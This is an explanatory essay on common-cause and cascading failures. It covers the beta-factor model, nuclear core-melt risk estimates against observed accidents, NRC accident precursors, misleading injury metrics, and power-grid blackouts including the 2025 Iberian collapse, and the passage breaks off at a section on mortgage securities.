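The *beta-factor model*, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s, is a simple way to include common causes in a fault tree. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the identical components at once, such as a maintenance mistake that a technician repeats on every pump. The other failures are independent. If one pump fails with probability *q*, then for two pumps

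P(both fail) = [(1 − β)*q*]² + β*q*

If *q* is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10%, the first term is less than 1 in a million and the second is 1 in 10,000.

| Identical pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,920 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

The third pump lowers the risk by less than 1%. A different kind of pump could lower it far more, even if it were less reliable. Suppose the third pump runs on steam instead of electricity and fails once in 100 demands, ten times as often as the others. If it shares no causes of failure with them, all three fail together only about once in a million demands.

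As in the hospital example, shared failures also mean fewer near misses per disaster. If the two pumps fail independently, exactly one fails about 2,000 times for every time both do. With a β of 10%, the ratio is about 18 to 1. Engineers can estimate β from records of single and double failures, but double failures are rare, so engineers often have to pool data from plants that differ in design and maintenance. The model assumes that every shared cause disables all the pumps, so it is too pessimistic when a shared cause disables only two out of three.

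A more serious weakness is that β can reflect only the kinds of shared failure that someone has already seen or imagined. A later NRC study of five plants acknowledged that analysts in 1975 were less aware of such failures, and it advised caution about any calculated frequency of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If the model overlooked a single cause of core damage with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, that cause would add more to the true frequency than all the modeled causes combined.

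The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that risk assessments assume that plants always meet safety requirements, contain no design errors and suffer no damage from ageing, although plants were reporting more than a thousand violations a year. The assessments also assume that the steel vessel around the core can't fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

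### Predicted and observed core melts

The *Reactor Safety Study* predicted about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The physicist Norman Rasmussen and the government engineer Saul Levine directed the three-year, $3 million study. According to an NRC history, their data were limited, but the executive summary presented the low probabilities so confidently that it hid the uncertainty. Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the NRC set up an outside review in 1977.

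Some of the failure rates soon looked too low. By 1980, new data suggested that steam-driven pumps failed 10 to 100 times as often as the study had assumed. NRC staff thought the new component data as a whole might triple their best estimate of core-melt frequency, to about one in 7,000 reactor-years.

Three accidents since 1975 have melted the cores of commercial power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Three cores melted at Fukushima, so the total can be counted as three accidents or five reactors. By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, roughly 5,000 of them in the United States. The table compares this record with the study's prediction.

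| What counts | Observed | Expected | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at US reactors | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 | 26% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| Reactors worldwide | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |

The last row is less damning than it looks, because its calculation treats the three reactors at Fukushima as independent. Chernobyl could arguably be left out, since the study covered US light-water reactors and the Soviet design was very different. Some critics, however, would add partial melts in older reactors, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and in two gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

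Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are consistent with a true frequency between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 32,000 reactor-years (a 95% confidence interval). The study's prediction of 1 in 20,000 is within this range, towards the optimistic end. The prediction may have been several times too low, but three accidents are too few to prove it.

Large releases of radioactivity are harder to reconcile with the calculations. Sornette and colleagues note that the calculated frequency of a large early release is typically about a tenth of that for core damage, because the containment building around the reactor should hold most of what escapes. Even at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the high end of the usual range, the expected number of large releases worldwide by 2011 was about 0.1. The actual number was between two and four, depending on how one counts the reactors at Fukushima. The containment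 worked at Three Mile Island. Chernobyl had no comparable building, and at Fukushima the containments lost their cooling for the same reason as the cores.

### One wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the power grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, so the first layers of protection worked. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high reached the plant, which its owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres.

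The water wrecked the cooling pumps on the shore and flooded most of the diesel generators, many of them in basements. It also flooded the switchboards that distributed their power, so a few generators that stayed dry were useless. Two of the three running reactors lost their batteries as well, which left their operators without working instruments. All three cores melted over the next few days.

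Multiplying separate failure rates would have made losing all the generators seem practically impossible. The *Reactor Safety Study* assumed that a diesel generator fails to start 3% of the time. If such failures were independent, ten generators would all fail together about once in 1.7 quadrillion attempts. But a single high wave could flood all of them, so the chance of losing them all was close to the chance of such a wave. If a wave that high comes once in 1,000 years, adding ten more generators in the same basements would make almost no difference.

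One generator at the plant did keep working. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground in a separate building, and it supplied enough power to save reactors 5 and 6, which were already shut down for maintenance. The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake's epicentre, also survived. A wave of about 13 metres hit it, but its builders had put it on ground nearly 15 metres high.

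A single wave was enough to defeat most of the layers of protection at Fukushima. The accident was therefore closer to having a dominant cause than to being an extraordinary coincidence, even though so much equipment failed. The wave was dominant only where the plant was low enough to flood, so the height of the site mattered more than the number of generators.

Sornette and colleagues argue that standard assessments were poorly suited to this kind of accident. They usually modelled one reactor at a time, with its surroundings intact, and neglected floods and earthquakes that damage a whole region. Most models left out pools of spent fuel, which also need cooling. Many specialists accept that the results do not represent the true risk and use them mainly to compare designs, find weak points and decide which improvements to make first.

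### How large the losses become

Core melts are too rare to show the shape of a size distribution, so Sornette and colleagues also used smaller events. They compared the losses from 99 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2009 with curves calculated in the 1970s. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had collected these events, each of which killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage.

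The observed losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, so a loss ten times as large was only about five times as rare. The calculated curve dropped steeply above $1 billion, where it underestimated the frequency of losses by a factor of about 100. Because the exponent is below 1, each tenfold range of loss sizes adds more to the expected loss than the range below it, in this case about twice as much. The average loss therefore depends mostly on the largest possible accident.

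Their cascade model can reproduce both curves with the two pairs of values from the earlier example. The pair that gave the much thinner tail fits the calculated losses, and the other pair fits the observed losses.

Sornette and colleagues also found that incidents fell from 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to slightly more than 2 a year afterwards, but that the shape of the loss curve did not detectably change. They concluded that the industry had become better at preventing incidents but no better at stopping them from growing. An extra independent safeguard at the start of a sequence would also make incidents less frequent without changing the shape of the loss curve.

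In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), a later and larger study, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette found a different shape for the distribution of accident costs. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an event fell by a factor of about 3.5, while the tail became heavier, with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. The study also found signs that the largest accidents were bigger than even a power law would predict, which might happen if control fails completely beyond some point. They estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, not counting any safety improvements made since.

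The exact numbers in both studies are open to doubt for good reasons. Sovacool's data came from historical archives and press reports, which probably missed many small incidents. The data also combine power reactors with other nuclear facilities, so the power law could be an artefact of the mixture. With only 99 events, a lognormal distribution might fit about as well. The calculated and observed curves may not include the same costs either, since Sovacool's figures include lost production. Sornette and colleagues say the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

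The cost of the largest accidents also depends on political decisions, such as how many people to evacuate and how thoroughly to clean the land. Two accidents account for most of the total, so a different estimate for either could change the results substantially. The evidence that calculated losses had too thin a tail is fairly strong, but the exponent and the forecast for the next Fukushima are much less certain.

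### Turning near misses into probabilities

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of accident began at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A false signal closed a feedwater valve. The relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a relay was missing from the relief valve's control circuit. The operators turned off the emergency pumps after about three minutes, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did.

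Operators at Davis-Besse found the stuck valve and closed the block valve after about 21 minutes, compared with 138 minutes at Three Mile Island. They also had more time, because their reactor was at 9% power and had run for the equivalent of only one day at full power, so its fuel produced much less heat after shutdown.

Mike Derivan, the Davis-Besse shift supervisor that day, later titled his account of the two accidents *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had seen the danger by early 1978 and urged the company to tell operators not to turn off the pumps in this situation. The company had not passed on the warning when the Three Mile Island accident began.

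The NRC started its *Accident Sequence Precursor* programme in the summer of 1979 to find such events systematically. The outside reviewers of the *Reactor Safety Study* had recommended something similar the year before. For each event, analysts use an event tree for the plant, set the failure probability of everything that failed to 1, and leave the other systems at their usual failure probabilities. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the event would have led to core damage.

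By the committee's estimates for Three Mile Island, the chance of core damage is 0.027 × 0.125, or about 1 in 300, if the relief valve has already stuck open. If the operators have also turned off the emergency pumps, it is 0.125, or 1 in 8. The estimate for Davis-Besse therefore depends on whether an analyst counts turning off the pumps there as a failure. In 1980, NRC staff did not, because the event was mild. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage for the event.

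Some reported faults don't start an accident but leave a plant less able to cope with one. Analysts calculate how much such a fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a backup pump is broken for three months, an event that requires the pump happens once in ten years, and without it the other defences fail in 1 of every 1,000 such events. The broken pump adds 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 40,000, to the chance of core damage. Analysts also check whether other equipment was out of service at the same time, since two faults that are minor separately may be serious together.

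The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and as a *significant* precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004) explains that the nuclear industry was unusually well placed to collect precursor data. Plants must report failures of safety functions, and the NRC keeps resident inspectors at every site, so he thought compliance was almost complete.

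Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how many core-damage accidents the recorded events would have produced on average, even if no core has melted. For example, if 100 events over 1,000 reactor-years each had a 1 in 1,000 probability of leading to core damage, the estimated frequency is one accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reported the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 closely and found 169 precursors. They estimated that severe core damage would occur once every 220 to 590 reactor-years, a frequency 34 to 90 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure for core melts. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. According to a preface to the report, the estimated frequency could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred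 times too high.

Analysts estimated a frequency of about 1 in 6,000 for 1980 and 1981. Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems, additional protection and weaker links between the failures in each event. But he warns against reading a long-term trend into the reports, because the NRC repeatedly changed its models and its criteria for choosing events.

The probabilities also do not show which kinds of near miss are most likely to recur. The NRC gave its highest score, 0.3, to a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where a power failure disabled instruments and the steam generators boiled dry. The Davis-Besse event scored a three-hundredth as much, but its sequence was the one that happened again and melted a core. Stuck relief valves were common, with three failures in about 150 demands. Sattison recommends ranking types of precursor by how often they occur as well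 as how dangerous they are.

Precursors have since become much rarer. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 10 in 2024 and 74 over the decade from 2015, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list is the damaged reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, with a probability of 6 in 1,000. But emergency diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, equalling the programme's record.

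Risk is very unevenly distributed even among near misses. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk. On average, each of these two contributed about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. The number of precursors could fall by half with little change in the total risk if the serious ones remained.

People can defeat redundancy without any equipment failing, as happened at Watts Bar in Tennessee in May 2024. One of two cooling trains was out of service for maintenance when an operator mistakenly closed a valve on the other, leaving neither available until the operator reopened the valve four minutes later. This was a clear near miss for the cooling system, although the added risk was too small for the NRC to count it as a precursor.

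### Why low injury rates can mislead

Many other industries have judged their safety by counting injuries instead. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an insurance researcher who claimed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Drawn as a triangle, the ratio suggests that reducing the small accidents at the bottom will prevent the large one at the top.

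Heinrich's ratio described similar accidents to the same person, and his "major" injuries did not have to be fatal. Nobody can check the figures, because the original records no longer exist. Even if the figures were right, they would not show that fewer minor injuries mean fewer explosions. If a refinery halves its injuries by preventing falls, the chance that a tower overfills with petrol components may not change.

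On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower overfilled at BP's refinery in Texas City. Liquid overflowed into an old vent system and out of a stack, the vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

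The US Chemical Safety Board found that the tower had run with abnormally high liquid levels in most of its start-ups over the previous five years, and that the same stack had released flammable vapour in eight earlier incidents. These events were warnings, but most hurt nobody and so did not affect the injury rate.

The same thing happened on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, company managers were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That evening the well blew out and killed 11 people. The crew had misread a pressure test and concluded that the well was sealed. Four months earlier, another rig with the same owner, Transocean, had nearly lost a well in the North Sea after its crew relied too heavily on a similar test. The lesson from that incident apparently never reached the Deepwater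 Horizon crew.

Small accidents are a better guide to large ones when both have the same causes and luck decides how bad they are. A loose guardrail might lead to a stumble, a broken wrist or a fatal fall, so counting stumbles near guardrails helps to predict deaths. Poor management can also cause both minor injuries and explosions, for example by leaving workers exhausted or equipment unrepaired. A high injury rate may therefore be a bad sign for both, but a low one is weak evidence about the risk of explosions.

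After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board pressed the oil and chemical industries to adopt better measures of safety. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard under which companies count leaks of hazardous material and times a safety system had to activate, whether or not anyone was hurt.

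## Power blackouts: failures that cause further failures

Large blackouts are far more common than core melts. North American utilities reported one about every 13 days in the 1980s and 1990s, and investigators have reconstructed some of the largest almost second by second. The early failures in a blackout often have separate causes, while the later ones happen because of the failures before them.

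Electricity spreads over every available path in a grid. When one transmission line disconnects, or *trips*, its power immediately moves to the other lines. Those lines heat up and sag, and automatic relays disconnect any line that touches something or seems to carry too much current.

### August 2003: from separate faults to a cascade

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy.

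| Time | Failure | Did earlier failures help cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | The regional coordinator's monitoring software stops giving reliable results | No |
| 13:31 | A generator near Cleveland shuts down | No |
| 14:14 | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room fails | No |
| 15:05 | A major line, at 44% of its capacity, touches a tree and trips | Hardly |
| 15:32 | A second major line, at 88%, touches a tree | Yes, it was carrying power from the first |
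| 15:41 | A third major line, at 93%, touches a tree | Yes |
| 15:39 to 16:08 | More than a dozen smaller lines trip | Yes |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line trips from overload, without touching anything | Yes |
| 16:10 to 16:13 | Lines and power plants trip across the north-east | Yes |

The first three failures were separate faults that left no customers without power, but because of them the operators did not see the first lines trip. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too tall along several lines, which was a common cause of the first three line failures. By 16:06, the shifted power was enough to trip a line without it touching a tree.

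Investigators estimated that the operators might have prevented the wider collapse by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth major line tripped. That is about a fortieth of the demand the blackout cut off.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force named four groups of causes: inadequate understanding of the system, inadequate awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate diagnostic support from the regional coordinator. Three of these concern what people knew. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) adds a shortage of reactive power, which was also central to Europe's largest recent blackout.

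### April 2025: too much voltage in Spain

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 because voltage rose in Spain, where many lines were carrying relatively little power. This was almost the opposite of the failure in Ohio, where lines carried too much power and voltage fell. The collapse cut off all 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and all 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation.

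Operators control voltage with *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published its final report in March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises it. In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures raised the voltage. They had also switched off some *shunt reactors*, devices that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, because voltage had dipped during the swings.

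At 12:32, voltage began to climb quickly. Large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power. Smaller plants also reduced output or disconnected, and some rooftop solar panels seem to have switched themselves off because the voltage was too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's press briefing, gives the times of the larger losses:

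| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Loss of 355 MW of generation near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Loss of 727 MW near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Loss of 928 MW in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and made other plants disconnect. The grid lost about 2,500 MW this way before the grids fell out of step. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to replace 3,000 MW, so the grid could probably have survived a loss of that size if the voltage had not also been rising.

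The panel found no single root cause. Power Magazine reports that no one factor would have been enough alone, which makes the blackout a conjunction as well as a cascade. The main factors were:

- Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts (kV), compared with 420 kV in most of Europe. Plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, so there was little or no margin.
- Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.
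- Several large conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than operators expected, and faced no financial penalty for it.
- Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules permitted.
- Operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand, and about 42% of the reactors' capacity was still disconnected at 12:32.

These factors were not independent, because Spanish regulation contributed to at least the first three and so weakened several defences at once. The automatic emergency plans worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for shortages of generation. The plans disconnect customers, which reduces the load on lines and so tends to raise the voltage further.

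The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More *inertia*, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe. Some details remain uncertain because the owners of several plants that tripped had no fault records. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that it could not always establish the order of events.

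ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind, but according to Power Magazine, the panel thought the blackout's root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that a separate panel had found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

### Who was responsible in Spain

The European panel deliberately assigned no liability, and the parties still disagree about who was to blame. Spain's large utilities blame Red Eléctrica, which operates the national grid. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports their association's claims that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of *synchronous* generation (large spinning generators, which help to control voltage) and that it had not corrected a known weakness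 despite several alerts. The utilities have an interest in blaming the grid operator, since the panel also found fault with power plants.

Spain's energy regulator, CNMC, has opened cases against both sides. It described signs of rule-breaking over long periods, but said that opening the cases did not in itself attribute the blackout to the companies involved, because the blackout had many causes (CNMC, 2026). In October 2026, the regulator also criticised how Red Eléctrica coordinated the restoration of power, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026).

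By December the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches. Only three cases alleged very serious breaches, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

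The courts may take longer. The oil company Repsol is seeking €120 million from its suppliers Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa, and has named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable (Irigoyen, 2026, *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*).

The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) also describes political doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants. In PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), the president of ENTSO-E says the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The panel's findings mostly support this. Renewable plants did make the voltage less stable, but largely because of how the rules required them to operate. The panel described the remedies as already technically feasible.

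### The sizes of blackouts

Whether the Iberian blackout was as large as the 2003 blackout depends on the measure. It cut off about half as much power but affected a similar number of people, and it lasted at most about 16 hours, compared with two days in parts of the United States.

In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) studied 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. They measured each blackout by the power lost, the number of customers affected, and the energy customers went without, which they estimated by multiplying the power lost by the restoration time. Utilities generally had to report an incident only if it cut off at least 300 MW for more than 15 minutes or 50,000 customers for an hour, so most small local power cuts are missing from the data.

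All three measures had tails close to a power law. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) collects similar results from other countries. The exponents below describe the chance of exceeding a given size, so they are lower by 1 than the figures in that paper, which describe the density of events at each size.

| Grid | Measure | Exponent | How many times rarer a blackout ten times as large is |
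|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Various | 0.3 to 1.0 | 2 to 10 |
| Sweden | Energy | 0.6 | 4 |
| New Zealand | Energy | 0.6 | 4 |
| Norway | Power | 0.7 | 5 |
| China | Energy | 0.8 | 6 |
| China | Power | 0.9 | 8 |

Most of these exponents are below 1, like the exponent for reactor losses, so the largest blackouts would account for most of the total harm. But the power law must end somewhere, because no blackout can exceed the total demand on a grid. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal reached that limit.

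An exponential distribution badly underestimates how often large blackouts happen. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested data on 211 blackouts, which affected about 254,000 customers on average and 7.5 million at most. If blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the chance that even one of the 211 would affect at least 7.5 million customers would be about 1 in 30 billion.

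It's fairer to fit both curves only to the 59 blackouts that affected at least 230,000 customers. The fitted power law, with an exponent of 1.3, predicts about 0.6 blackouts affecting 7.5 million or more, while an exponential predicts at most about 0.0013. A blackout that large did happen, and the power law makes it almost 500 times as likely as the exponential does. But the fitted range runs only from 230,000 to 7.5 million, a factor of 33, and a lognormal distribution fits about as well.

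### The branching-process model

A *branching process* is a simple model of how failures spread. Each outage causes a random number of further outages, *m* on average, and each of those can cause more. One failure can set off several at once, unlike in the simple cascade described earlier.

If a blackout starts with *n* outages, the next stage has *nm* on average, the one after that *nm*², and so on. When *m* is below 1, these add up to

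average total = *n*/(1 − *m*)

The average total, including the initial outage, is therefore 2 if *m* is 0.5 and 10 if *m* is 0.9. The probability of a very large total differs by much more. The figures below assume that there is one initial outage and that the number of further outages each outage causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events.

| *m* | Average total | Chance of at least 10 outages | Chance of at least 100 |
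|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4% | 1 in 57 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19% | 1.7%, or 1 in 57 |
| 1 | Infinite | 26% | 8% |

When *m* is exactly 1, the chance of exceeding a size follows a power law with exponent 0.5. When *m* is slightly below 1, the curve looks like that power law up to a certain size and then falls exponentially. Dobson and colleagues calculate that the change happens at 1/(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) outages, which is about 5 for an *m* of 0.5, 187 for 0.9 and 20,000 for 0.99. A grid can therefore appear to follow a power law over the whole observable range even if *m* isn't exactly 1.

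Another model by the same researchers, called CASCADE, shows how *m* depends on load. It has 1,000 identical components, each with a random load and a capacity of 1. When one fails, it adds 0.0004 to the load on each of the others. At higher average loads, more components are within 0.0004 of their limit. Each failure pushes about 0.5 others over the limit at an average load of 60%, rising to 0.9 at 78%, 1 at 80% and 2 at 90%.

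At 90%, there is a 14% chance that the initial disturbance causes no failures and an 80% chance that all 1,000 components fail. The remaining cascades are all small. A grid loaded past the critical point could therefore go from minor faults to a total blackout with no medium-sized blackouts as a warning.

Estimates of *m* from real grids are lower than these theories might suggest. Ian Dobson later estimated it from more than nine years of line outages recorded by a US utility. On average, an outage led to well under 0.5 further outages, but outages spread more easily in the later stages of a cascade. The average covers only line outages, most of which happened on ordinary days.

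A low average *m* can also include a few dangerous days. Suppose *m* is 0.9 on one day in a hundred and 0.5 on the rest. The average is 0.504, but the chance that an outage leads to at least 100 in total is about 1 in 5,700, ten million times higher than if *m* were always 0.5. Nearly all the large cascades would happen on the few days when the grid is stressed, much as the hospital's checks failed together in emergencies.

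### Why the sizes might follow a power law

Cascades can explain a power law if grids operate near the critical point, but it isn't obvious why they would. The leading explanation is *self-organised criticality*, the idea that a system's own dynamics keep it near a critical point. The standard example is a sandpile. Adding grains makes it steeper, avalanches make it shallower, and it settles near a slope where avalanches of all sizes occur.

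In a grid, rising demand plays the role of the added sand. Carreras and colleagues assume that demand grows by about 2% a year. This growth uses up spare capacity until blackouts become more common. Engineers then strengthen the parts that failed, and blackouts become rarer until demand uses up the new capacity too. In a simulation called OPA, this process brought the average load on lines to about 70% of capacity, and blackout sizes followed a power law similar to the one for North American blackouts.

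The historical data provide some support. Carreras and colleagues found moderate correlations between blackout sizes over periods from 100 to 3,000 days, close to those in a simulated sand pile. The times between blackouts looked random, which suggests that the correlations came from the state of the grid rather than from whatever triggered the blackouts. But the researchers acknowledge that no test can settle the question, and 15 years is a short time to detect a process that may take decades.

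The theory also assumes that demand keeps growing. US electricity demand barely grew from about 2008 to the early 2020s, so that period could provide a better test. If utilities kept strengthening their grids in those years, large blackouts should have become rarer, but utilities may instead have cut back on upgrades.

In a rival theory, *highly optimised tolerance*, power laws come from good engineering. Designers have a limited budget for protection and spend more of it where failures are common, so places where failures are rare have weaker defences, and failures there spread further. Suppose the size of a blackout is inversely proportional to the protection at the place where it starts. The best use of the budget is then to protect each place in proportion to the square root of its failure rate. A place where failures are 100 times rarer gets a tenth of the protection, so a blackout that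 starts there is ten times as large.

This version predicts an exponent of exactly 1, which is at the top of the range in the table, so it fits some measures better than others. Dobson and colleagues report that the theory fits the North American data better if it assumes that designers misallocate some of their budget, but adding adjustable parts to a theory usually improves its fit. The theory also predicts that the largest blackouts will come from events that designers neglected. Spain fits that prediction quite well, because engineers had designed its emergency plans for shortages and not for high voltage.

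The Iberian blackout is harder to reconcile with models in which heavily loaded lines cause cascades, because lightly loaded lines helped to raise the voltage. The grid was still close to a limit, but the limit was on voltage. Self-organised criticality could perhaps apply to voltage margins too, but OPA does not represent them because it treats voltage as the same everywhere.

The power law does not seem to come just from the varying sizes of storms and grids, which could produce one without cascades. A hurricane cuts off more customers than a thunderstorm, and a fault in a big city affects more people than one in a small town. But the distribution kept the same shape when Carreras and colleagues left out the 212 of 427 North American blackouts that involved weather. A separate analysis of the eastern and western grids gave similar results for each.

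These checks show that storms or a mixture of the two grids are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They don't rule out other mixtures, such as utilities and cities of very different sizes. There is good evidence that large blackouts grow through cascades, because investigators have seen this in their records. The claim that economic and engineering pressures keep grids near a critical point has much weaker support.

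### Preventing small blackouts can cause large ones

If self-organisation is real, preventing small blackouts could make large ones more common. Dobson and colleagues describe a test of this in OPA on a standard test grid with 118 connection points. An overloaded line in the simulation might normally trip, but the researchers prevented this whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded, as if operators had become better at dealing with minor problems. Cascades with few line outages became rarer, but once the grid had adjusted over the long run, large cascades became more frequent.

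This happened because blackouts led to stronger lines in the simulation. With fewer small blackouts, the grid received fewer upgrades while demand kept growing. It then ran with less spare capacity, so a disturbance that got past the new protection could spread further. Something similar can happen in forests when firefighters put out every small fire and fuel builds up for a larger one.

The result depends on that link between blackouts and upgrades. Real utilities also strengthen their grids in response to demand forecasts, near misses and simulated failures. If they keep doing so after small blackouts become rarer, the effect should be weaker or absent. Dobson and colleagues also say it is an open question how close real grids are to the simulation's long-run balance. The finding is a reason to watch spare capacity when small blackouts decline, but it isn't evidence that utilities should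 tolerate small blackouts.

### How planners use this

Planners have traditionally relied on the *N − 1 rule*, which requires a grid with *N* components to keep working after the loss of any one of them. The rule is practical because there are few enough cases to check. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 single failures, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. After one failure, operators must adjust the grid so that it could survive another. In North America in 2003, they had 30 minutes to do this. FirstEnergy's second major line tripped 27 minutes after the first, and the company's operators had not begun to adjust the grid because they did not know about the first failure.

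The rule offers less protection when many components respond to the same condition. In Spain, voltage was rising because plants had reduced their output, which is not a component failure. Plants in several provinces then disconnected within seconds of one another.

Cascade models simulate what happens after the first failures. Planners can raise the load in a simulation until the average blackout suddenly becomes much larger, then keep the real grid below that level. Dobson and colleagues propose making that level an operating limit, like the existing limits on voltage and line temperature. They also propose monitoring *m*, but caution that simple models still need to be checked against real cascades. The industry had already used one simulation program, TRELSS, to help evaluate plans for new transmission lines.

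Running a grid further from its limits costs money every day to lower the chance of a rare disaster. Measures that stop failures from spreading may be a cheaper way to reduce *m*. The European panel recommends many such measures, including making shunt reactors switch automatically, having renewable plants respond to voltage, and keeping solar panels connected through brief surges. It also recommends keeping Spain's main grid between 380 and 420 kV, which would restore a margin between operating voltages and those at which plants disconnect.

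The panel also wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even when no customer loses power. Treating these events as near misses, much as US nuclear regulators treat precursors, could reveal faulty settings before many plants disconnect together. The recommendations are voluntary. After the 2003 blackout, the US-Canadian task force called for a single body to set and enforce reliability rules, and Congress made such rules mandatory in 2005.

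## Mortgage securities before 2008: defaults assumed to be independent

Before 2008, US banks turned risky home loans into securities that rating agencies considered extremely safe. The ratings depended on borrowers not defaulting in large numbers at the same time. When house prices fell across the country, many borrowers defaulted at once, and the losses helped cause a global financial crisis.

### How risky loans became safe securities

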